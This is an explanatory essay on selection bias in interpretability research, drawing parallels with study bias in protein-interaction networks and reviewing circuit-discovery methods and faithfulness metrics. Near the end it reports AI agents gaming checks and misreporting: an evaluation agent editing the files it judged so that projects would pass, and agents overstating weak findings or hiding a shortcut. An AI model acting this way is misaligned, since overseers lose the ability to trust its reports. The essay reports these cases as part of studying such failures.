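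Teams that study the same small model can check one another's results and build on shared software. Returning to known components therefore helps guard against errors, though it also introduces bias. That bias does little harm to claims about GPT-2 Small, but more to claims about language models in general.

A simple task can also have a surprising solution. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People would add the numbers and carry digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. So the objection that researchers choose tasks whose mechanism they can already guess does not apply to every simple task.

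A researcher can show that an attention head can copy names by finding just one that does, however they found it, but they need a representative sample to show that most heads have a role people can understand. Hand-picked examples mislead when readers take proof that something exists as evidence that it is common. Wang and colleagues reduced that risk by stating why they had chosen their task.

The defence is weaker for claims about the safety of advanced models. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models, or on selected subtasks in larger ones, may favour methods that fail in the settings that matter most for safety. A method's record on simple cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

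### The same bias in protein research

Researchers can measure how expert choice affects a body of knowledge by comparing two maps of the interactions between proteins, which carry out many of their functions by binding to one another. Curators compile one map from published small studies, in which experts test proteins that interest them. The other map comes from large screens, in which a laboratory tests thousands of proteins by one procedure.

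Batada, Hurst and Tyers (2006), in *Evolutionary and Physiological Importance of Hub Proteins*, did this for baker's yeast. Their curated map contained 11,334 interactions from about 30 years of papers. They ranked the proteins in each map by number of partners, and those with the most are called hubs. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The top tenths of the two rankings had 29% of their proteins in common, and the top twentieths had 24%. Unrelated rankings would share about 10% and 5%, so the maps agree to some extent, but most of the leading hubs in one map were not leading hubs in the other.

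Researchers study some proteins more than others, which explains part of the difference. In *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*, Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg (2010) compared each yeast protein's number of partners with the number of papers that mention it. On logarithmic scales, with the proteins averaged in groups of five, the number of papers accounted for 59% of the variation in the number of partners in the curated data and 4% in the combined results of three large screens. On the fitted lines, a protein with twice as many papers had about 39% more partners in the curated data and 6% more in the screens.

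Human proteins show a similar pattern. In many experiments, biologists choose one protein as the "bait" and look for others that bind to it. Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, found a correlation of 0.52 between how often researchers had used a protein as bait and how many binding partners it had. Proteins involved in cancer were especially common among the most frequent baits.

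This cast doubt on a well-known claim from several earlier papers that cancer proteins have more partners than other proteins. In the raw data, the difference was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Schaefer and colleagues then replaced each cancer protein with a random non-cancer protein that researchers had used as bait about equally often, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 6% of these random sets had a higher average number of partners than the cancer proteins, so the difference in averages was no longer significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference in medians was. Cancer proteins may therefore have somewhat more partners than others, but much of the original difference came from how much researchers had studied them.

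Biologists also concentrate on what they can study easily. According to *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that the neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues. Such genes are harder to study with standard methods. For example, other species may have no close counterpart that biologists could study in the laboratory.

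The tendency to return to known proteins shows in the order of discoveries. Wang, Clark and Ma'ayan (2015), in *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies*, dated about 50,000 interactions between mammalian proteins by the papers that reported them. Discoveries about the same protein came in bursts, and for many proteins they came faster and faster. When the researchers randomly shuffled the dates, fewer proteins showed this acceleration. When they added the results of large screens, the times between discoveries resembled those in shuffled data.

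They explain the bursts with a model in which known proteins attract further study. If *k* is the number of partners that biologists have already found for a protein, the chance that they next discover the link between proteins *i* and *j* is proportional to:

1 + *k*ᵢ + *k*ⱼ

A link between two unstudied proteins has a weight of 1, while a link between proteins with 12 and 7 known partners has a weight of 20. Simulations produced strongly accelerating proteins when they used this rule, but not when every link had the same chance. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true network, and the rule produced the acceleration only when the simulated network had real hubs.

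### How uneven study can produce hubs

Many biologists believe that protein networks follow a power law, meaning that the share of proteins with *k* partners is:

P(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−α)

A power law implies many proteins with few partners and a few hubs with very many. If the exponent α is 3, proteins with 20 partners are one-eighth as common as proteins with 10. The usual explanation is gene duplication during evolution. The protein made by the copied gene binds to the same partners as the original, so proteins with many partners tend to gain more.

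Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, investigated whether biased testing could produce the same pattern. They combined 41,862 studies of human proteins into a network of 471,693 interactions. The number of interactions per protein followed a power law, and so did the number of times researchers had used each protein as bait. But among individual studies with at least 200 interactions, about 3.5 times as many did not fit a power law as did.

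Merging studies could create the power-law pattern. When Blumenthal and colleagues merged 100 randomly chosen studies, none of which followed a power law, the merged network followed one in 53% of their trials. With 300 studies, it followed one in 83%.

They then proved that frequent testing can create apparent hubs even in a network that has none. Take the extreme case in which no two proteins interact, so every reported interaction is a false positive. Let *n* be the number of proteins, *f* the chance that one test gives a false positive, and *b*(*u*) the number of times that researchers use protein *u* as bait. In a simplified experiment, each bait meets every other protein:

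1. Proteins *u* and *v* meet *b*(*u*) + *b*(*v*) times, because either can be the bait.
2. If *f* is small, the chance of at least one false positive between them is about *f* × (*b*(*u*) + *b*(*v*)).
3. Adding this up over all possible partners *v*, and writing B for the total number of bait uses, gives:

expected partners of *u* ≈ *f* × (*n* × *b*(*u*) + B)

The term *f* × B is the same for every protein, so differences in the number of reported partners depend only on how often researchers used each protein as bait. If bait use follows a power law, the number of reported partners does too.

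Blumenthal and colleagues simulated this with 16,777 proteins, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,700, and the real record of bait use. With these figures, each use as bait adds about 10 false partners, so a protein used 50 times gets about 490. The simulated network passed the same statistical test for a power law as the real one, although it contained no true interactions.

The proof shows that a power law in the combined data is weak evidence for hubs in the real network, not that the real network lacks them. Blumenthal and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions are simple, since a real experiment can't test a bait against proteins that are absent from the cells it uses. In further simulations, they compared networks with and without true hubs. Once the false positive rate passed a threshold of about 0.6% to 2.5%, depending on the settings, the real data no longer favoured either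 kind. They cite estimates of 10% to 40% for the actual rate.

Before Blumenthal and colleagues corrected for bait use, the top 50 hubs included many proteins linked to cancer. When they corrected for it by counting only the interactions in which a protein was prey, the top 50 included many chaperones, which help other proteins fold. Chaperones are plausible hubs because most human proteins need this help. But two other corrections gave different lists, and the researchers say there is no reliable way to separate the effects of uneven study from those of experimental error.

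### Large screens have biases of their own

A procedure applied in the same way to every protein can still detect some proteins more easily than others. Schaefer and colleagues call this technical bias, as distinct from study bias, which comes from researchers' interests. In one common screening method, researchers pull a bait protein out of a cell extract and identify whatever sticks to it, which favours proteins that are abundant in the cell. Another method, the yeast two-hybrid test, favours pairs that meet in the cell nucleus.

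The yeast data show both kinds of bias. The figures on papers come from Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg, and the others from Batada and colleagues:

| Measure | Curated small studies | Large screens |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in partners that papers account for | 59% | 4% |
| Correlation of a protein's abundance with its number of partners | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Known partners of the chaperone Ssa1 | 44 | 2 |
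| Known partners of the chaperone Ssa3 | 18 | 2 |

Some biologists had reported that hubs, the proteins with many interaction partners, evolve more slowly than other proteins. Batada and colleagues found this pattern in the screens but not in the data curated from small studies, where the correlation was close to zero. Abundant proteins evolve slowly, and screens find more partners for them, so the screening method can itself produce this pattern.

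Experts who spend years on one protein also find things that a screen misses. Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg looked at how researchers had detected the curated interactions. For well-studied proteins, 23.5% of the interactions had support from laborious biochemical tests, compared with 11.1% for the rest, and fewer had support from the yeast two-hybrid test. After allowing for interactions that are hard to detect, they estimated that yeast has at least 37,600 direct interactions, whereas earlier estimates were typically around 20,000.

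Some of the extra partners of famous proteins may be real. Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg were surprised to find even a weak link between the number of papers on a protein and the number of partners found in screens, since a protein's fame should not affect a screen's results. They infer that well-studied proteins probably have more partners. *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, which predicts interactions by computer, also finds more partners for them. The data used to develop the prediction program may have introduced some bias, so this is suggestive at best. Still, experts may choose certain proteins because they are important, and a correction that removes every effect of attention could also remove some real differences between proteins.

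Published reports can be biased even when the screen is fair. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 15 studies that had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable human genes across the whole genome. The studies found 9,268 genes whose loss had an effect, but their titles and abstracts named only 18. No abstract could name thousands of genes, but earlier papers had covered these 18 significantly more than the typical gene on the full list, which had received about as much attention as human genes in general.

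In 148 studies that measured gene activity, researchers named 161 of the 18,295 genes they had found, again mostly well-studied ones. Papers that cited the screens also concentrated on well-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues conclude that scientists lose sight of the neglected genes between finishing the experiment and writing it up.

Fear of a poor reception does not seem to justify passing over less popular genes. In biomedical research as a whole, papers on these genes tend to receive more citations, and for large screens there was no significant relation between a gene's popularity and citations. Convenience may matter more. Among the yes-or-no properties of genes that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether a gene reached the title or abstract was whether researchers could order ready-made DNA for working with it.

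### Where the comparison with neural networks holds

Uneven attention can mislead interpretability researchers in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each study has a 5% chance of wrongly giving an attention head a role in the behaviour it examines. A head that appears in 60 studies will have three false roles on average, while a head that appears in two will have 0.1. Someone who combined the studies' results would mistake the first head for a hub. Approximate searches also have technical biases. For example, edge attribution patching tends to miss edges where the gradient is flat.

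The comparison with biology fails on access. Biologists may lack an antibody for a protein, or the cells in a screen may not produce it. In a neural network, a researcher with the weights can read and alter every component. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems. A lack of tools is therefore a weaker excuse for ignoring most of a network's components than for ignoring most human genes, although the computation that large models require still limits what researchers can study.

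No search can try every input, however. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens. A component that matters only on unusual prompts will look useless on ordinary ones. The choice of text can also change what a component seems to mean. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which people read the passages that most strongly activated certain directions in BERT. These readers gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from.

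A network's components also have no single correct ranking, because a head may be vital for one behaviour and irrelevant to another. Whether two proteins can bind under given conditions, by contrast, has one answer. The correlation of 0.37 therefore can't be used to estimate how much hand-chosen studies and systematic searches of neural networks would disagree. Interpretability researchers would have to compare the two approaches directly, using the same model, behaviour and prompts.

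### Remedies in reporting

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report how many behaviours, prompts and components they tried. In the invented example, readers would learn far more from "6 of 40" than from six success stories. Lindsey and colleagues reported such a rate, about a quarter, for their attribution graphs. Outsiders can't easily work out these numbers afterwards. Komiyama and Maehara show how to correct a p-value for selection, but the correction requires the number of datasets the researcher chose from, and it is so strict that it also hides real but modest improvements.

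They propose an inspector instead, someone who tests a fresh random sample after publication and compares it with the published results. If the spread of the results is 1, the comparison is:

*z* = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/*n*ₚ + 1/*n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ₚ and *n*ᵢ are the sizes of the two samples. Suppose a paper describes 16 features with an average score of 1.2, and an inspector finds an average of 0.1 for 16 random features from the same dictionary. Then *z* is 1.1 / 0.354, or about 3.1. A gap that large in the paper's favour would occur by chance about one time in a thousand, so the published features are almost certainly not typical.

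Researchers can also draw the random sample themselves. If they can explain 30 of 50 randomly chosen components, they can estimate that their method works for about 60% of the pool, give or take 14 percentage points. A sample of 50 gives nearly the same precision for a pool of 10,000 components as for a pool of 10 million, so larger models do not need larger samples. Random sampling is harder for behaviours, because nobody has a complete list of them. A researcher can sample tokens from ordinary text and try to explain the model's prediction of each one, but the result will depend on the text.

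Readers could judge positive results if researchers also published negative ones. Blumenthal and colleagues ask biologists to report tests in which proteins did not bind, so that databases can require a minimum share of positive results. For the attention head in the example above, three positive reports are what chance would produce if 57 other studies tested it and found nothing, but they are strong evidence if only three studies ever tested it.

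Software can help researchers notice their habits in choosing what to write about. Richardson and colleagues built a tool that takes the list of genes from an experiment and shows which ones scientists have neglected. An interpretability team could similarly list, next to each high-scoring component, how many earlier papers discussed it.

Preregistration goes further than setting thresholds in advance. The researcher deposits the whole plan, including the components, prompts and tests, in a public registry before running the experiment, so readers can check the paper against the plan. This suits studies that test a definite claim. For exploratory work, researchers can explore freely first and then register a test on new prompts.

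A medical trial's registration usually predates the patients' results, but an interpretability researcher can run an experiment on an open model in minutes and register the plan after seeing the result. Registration is therefore more convincing if a separate team holds back the test prompts or runs the final experiment. Registration also does not address the choice of task, since a researcher can preregister a study of an easy behaviour as readily as a study of a hard one.

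## Whether automation removes the researcher's choices or moves them

A person must still choose the task, the prompts, their corrupted versions and the metric before an automated search can run. Critics argue that expert bias enters at this stage instead.

Rai and colleagues object more specifically that searches such as EAP-IG average each edge's score over all the prompts in a dataset and return one circuit. That makes sense only if the model handles every prompt in the same way, which the procedure doesn't check. They call such searches hypothesis-driven because the searches depend on the researcher's untested guess that a set of prompts forms one task.

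### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong by mixing prompts from two tasks and running the search as if they were a single task. They used four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition ("10 + 50 ="), completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as medicine in one and a rose in another, and then must name the object in one of them.

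Each search used 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the two separate circuits is nearly useless on the other's task, which suggests that the model solves the tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on the mixture of both tasks does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only its scores could conclude that it is a single mechanism.

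The search had largely merged two mechanisms. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

EAP-IG gave similar results for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The mixture can be uneven. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the Mary-and-John task. When Mary-and-John prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit scored 88% as high on that task as a circuit found for it alone.

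Two of the nine pairs tested with the cruder EAP did not show the effect. For addition and entity binding in Llama, EAP's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured one task. Rai and colleagues conclude that a search can merge mechanisms without any sign in the faithfulness score, but does not do so with every mixture. The size limit may also matter. A 5% circuit in Llama contains about 50,000 of the model's roughly one million edges, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms.

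### Several circuits for one task

Few researchers would mix addition with boxes by accident. A more realistic risk is that prompts which look like one task to a person are several tasks to the model. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 versions of their four tasks, changing one of three things at a time:

- **Complexity**, such as three names in the sentence instead of two.
- **Syntax**, such as the order of the names, or which of eight boxes the question is about.
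- **Domain**, such as "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John.

They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. To judge whether the circuit for version *i* also works on version *j*, they compared it with the circuit found for *j* itself:

shortfall = faithfulness of *j*'s circuit on *j* − faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random resamples of a version's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the version's noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two versions' noise floors. For example, if *j*'s own circuit scores 0.85 on *j*, *i*'s circuit scores 0.70, and the floors are 0.04 and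 0.06, the transfer fails because the shortfall of 0.15 exceeds 0.06.

They applied this test to 136 pairs of versions across three models:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

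The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, since one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. The totals depend mostly on entity binding, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from it. The Mary and John result matters more for the published literature, because the task is a standard one and only 3 of the 21 pairs of its versions transferred both ways.

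However, the noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used to find each circuit, so some of the smaller shortfalls may reflect an unstable search. Two circuits can also have different edges and still compute the same thing. Comparing edges would not have reliably shown which pairs did, because the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

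### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to let the model's own activity divide the dataset. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, adds a grouping step before an ordinary search:

1. **Score each prompt separately.** For every prompt, estimate how much each edge contributes to the answer, without averaging over prompts.
2. **Simplify the scores.** Mark the smallest set of edges that together hold 99% of the prompt's total score, ignoring signs, with a 1, and all others with a 0.
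3. **Reduce.** Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. **Cluster.** Sort the prompts into groups with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that puts each item in the group with the nearest average.
5. **Search.** Run the usual circuit search on each group.

Suppose a model has four edges, and their scores on one prompt are 0.60, −0.30, 0.095 and 0.005. The first three account for 99.5% of the total absolute score, so the prompt becomes the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). A second prompt that becomes (0, 0, 1, 1) would probably end up in another group.

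The grouping worked well on all three mixtures of different tasks, with every cluster containing prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 Small, the method formed four clusters of Mary-and-John prompts and three of repeated sequences. Circuits from one task's clusters did well on almost none of the other task's prompts.

Splitting any dataset into small groups will produce circuits that differ somewhat, so the researchers repeated the procedure with random groups. When the dataset mixed two tasks, each random group contained both and produced a circuit that worked on both. The clustering had therefore found a real division that random splitting did not.

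The comparison was less favourable within a single task. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters mostly separated the two versions. The resulting circuits also split by version, clearly in four cases and weakly in a fifth, whereas random groups produced a split in two cases. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping. The method thus detects large differences, but smaller ones are hard to distinguish from the effects of splitting the data.

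The within-task tests also relied on information from the researchers. For the mixed tasks, the algorithm chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data with no structure. On the smaller within-task datasets, this method produced too many clusters, so the researchers used the number of versions they had written, which someone with a new dataset wouldn't know.

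Data-driven discovery replaces one large choice (which prompts count as a task) with several technical ones, such as the 99% cut-off, the 20 dimensions and the number of clusters. These are less likely to reflect a researcher's theory of the task, but they still affect the result. A person must also interpret each cluster, and the method can only divide the dataset it is given. Marks and colleagues clustered ordinary text, so the behaviours they studied depended more on the model.

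### A circuit for every prompt

A researcher can also avoid averaging by tracing each prompt separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which explains why an attention head attends where it does. Attribution graphs don't explain this because they hold attention patterns fixed.

A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score. With *x* for the stream at the token that attends, *y* for the stream at the token it attends to, and Ω for the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, the score is *x*ᵀΩ*y*. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate channels:

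score = Σ (*x* · *u*ₖ) σₖ (*v*ₖ · *y*)

Each channel *k* reads one direction *u* at the first token and one direction *v* at the second, with strength σ. Since the stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can list every combination of an earlier component and a channel. It ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention and removes them, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

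Suppose the stream at "to" has a component of 3 along *u*, the stream at "Mary" has a component of 1.5 along *v*, and σ is 2. The score is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. If one earlier head wrote 2 of the 3 along *u*, removing its signal lowers the score to 3. If the only rival token scores 5 through other channels, attention to "Mary" falls from 98% to 12%, so this signal clearly mattered.

ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, which removes one of the choices that most affect patching results. Researchers still choose the task and the answer whose score they trace, and they set the threshold by a rule of thumb that depends on the model and dataset. The method also does not trace what caused the MLP blocks to write their signals.

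Franco and colleagues traced the circuits for Mary-and-John prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of names, then clustered them. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of names. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, they clustered by wording instead. A person could not easily have guessed this difference between the models. However, the clusters could reflect only differences that the researchers had built into the prompts.

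Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, one of the Name Movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, appears in both clusters but receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. An average over both kinds of prompt would show that the head matters but obscure the difference in what it receives.

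The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote the descriptions, and a language model also judged whether each one fit passages that activate the signal better than it fit random passages. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test can rule out descriptions that fit no better than chance, but a description that passes can still be imprecise.

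### How the test changes the verdict

Once a researcher has a circuit, its score depends on how they test it. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the tests in seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. It then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in their own test:

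| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of reference sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

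The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablated edges at specific token positions, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

The last row of the table concerns only the order of arithmetic, whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But the circuit's difference is 75% of the full model's on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which averages to 138%. In the retest, scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

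The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. One of the small networks compiled from a program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with its value from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, so the edge can be left out.

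This explains why ACDC seemed to do badly on compiled networks when it used corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues had graded it against a circuit that was correct for ablation with zeros, so the low score reflected a mismatch between the search and the reference circuit. When the 2024 study graded three search methods against the circuit that matched their type of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

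The right ablation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences suits a study of how GPT-2 outputs the right name, but it preserves whatever makes the model output a name at all. To study that, the researcher should replace activations with zeros.

Later work finds that the choice of search method can matter as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP, another gradient method, on six tasks in five models. For every prompt, they kept the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks, and they defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 24 components each, with 9 in common, have an overlap of 9 / 39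 = 0.23.

That was also the average overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG favours MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models and recur across tasks.

The choice of units also changed the conclusion. With whole heads and blocks, a median of 88.6% of a prompt's EAP-IG circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A researcher who studied only these units would conclude that the model reuses general machinery. With single neurons, the median share fell to 3.9%, and removing a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit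 did, so a researcher who studied only neurons would conclude that each task has its own machinery.

Some results are less fragile. Li and Subramani set ablated activations to zero in their main experiments, then repeated the experiments using average values instead, and their conclusions held. Repeating an analysis with several reasonable settings can show which findings depend on the researcher's choices.

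### Whether AI agents choose less partially

Language-model agents can now design experiments, run them and revise their hypotheses, so they could in principle take over the remaining choices. But these agents have learned from published papers, so they may have picked up the habits and favourite examples of the researchers who wrote them.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A researcher gives it a task, 20 prompts and the components of a known circuit. For each component, the agent proposes three to five hypotheses, designs experiments such as activation patching on new prompts, and repeats this until it settles on a description. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. A final step groups components with similar descriptions.

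The agent therefore chose the experiments but not the behaviour or the components to study. It did try prompts beyond the standard ones, such as a version of the Mary-and-John task that replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether a head responded only to human names.

The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to compare the agent's descriptions with those in published analyses of six circuits. The agent often agreed with the human experts, but not consistently. It did about as well as a simpler system in which the agent's underlying model saw a fixed set of results and answered in one step. Letting the agent choose its experiments did not clearly improve the final descriptions, although this comparison did not measure the quality of the investigation.

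The published answers were also imperfect. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published answer would therefore have penalized it for a correct conclusion.

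Claude's memory of published work was a more serious problem. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the analysis, it never said that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, so imperfect agreement with a paper does not prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

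To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude were reciting the paper, noise should make little difference. Its accuracy fell sharply when α was above 0.7, so it relied considerably on the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. With α at 0.5, a real value of 0.8 mixed with a shuffled value of 0.1 still gives 0.45. Claude may therefore have recognised the pattern through the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

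An evaluation without published answers would avoid this problem. Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads, reasoning that swapping two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were more interchangeable with their own group than with others. On the Mary-and-John task, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The experts' groups also scored higher than the agent's average on the other four tasks tested this way. The score measures how well the heads are grouped, but not whether the description of their role is correct.

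In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined what AI agents do when they write up a whole study. They collected 30 interpretability projects. An agent tried to replicate a published finding in ten of them and explored an open question set by the researchers in another ten. People carried out the remaining ten. A second agent, MechEvalAgent, then read each report, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results, and tested whether they held in new settings.

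More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims matched the evidence. These standards are strict, since a project counted as failing if it failed one item in any of three evaluation runs. Many of the errors were minor, such as missing software packages, and they occurred in human projects too.

Agents also made errors in choosing what to report. One agent that replicated the Mary-and-John study wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent may have repeated a conclusion it remembered from its training data. In an open-ended study of unanswerable questions, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit even though removing it did only 0.73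 times as much damage as removing random components.

Human reviewers checked the same projects and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one checked each project, so the comparison is not fully independent. Some disagreements were about how to read a checklist item. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to judge so that a project would pass. The team mostly stopped this with stricter instructions and file restrictions.

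In both studies, researchers gave the agents their topics, so neither study tested whether an agent would choose behaviours more fairly than a person. But an agent can leave a fuller record of its choices than most human papers contain, including its original plan, code and failed attempts. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, an agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report. MechEvalAgent found the shortcut in the code. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72 instead of 0.66.

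## Whether components can be scored one at a time

EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching all score components or edges one at a time. Components affect one another's contributions, so a ranking based on these scores can leave out parts that the model depends on.

### Single effects and joint effects

For two components A and B, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that their single effects do not add up to:

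interaction(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The table shows three cases in which removing both components costs the model 1 point of logit difference:

| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits include a redundant case, in which a later component needs only one of its two input heads, and a case in which it needs both. Redundant heads each score 0 when removed alone, so a search that drops low-scoring components will discard both, although the model fails without them. When both heads are necessary, each scores 1, and the sum is twice the effect of removing them together. The signs of these interactions reverse when a researcher restores components in a corrupted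 run instead of removing them from a clean one.

Testing every pair of components can still miss an effect. If any one of three heads is sufficient for a task, removing one or two of them does not reduce performance, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is 0. The effect of removing all three is entirely a three-way interaction, which is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions. A set of *n* components has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible interactions, almost as many as it has subsets.

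In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. The four S-Inhibition heads depend on nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 pairs across the two groups have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. A single score for a head can be very misleading. Restoring Name Mover head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29.

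Whole groups of heads interact too. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was present, but raised it by about 1.1 when the circuit had already been removed.

Some benchmarks don't reveal this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled into transformer weights, and in 99 of them no component interacted with the rest of the network. A search that ignores interactions can succeed on such a network and still fail on a trained one.

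### Self-repair and the search for backups

In self-repair, later components make up for one that a researcher has removed. An earlier name for this is the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads for each one cut off. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, takes its title from that name.

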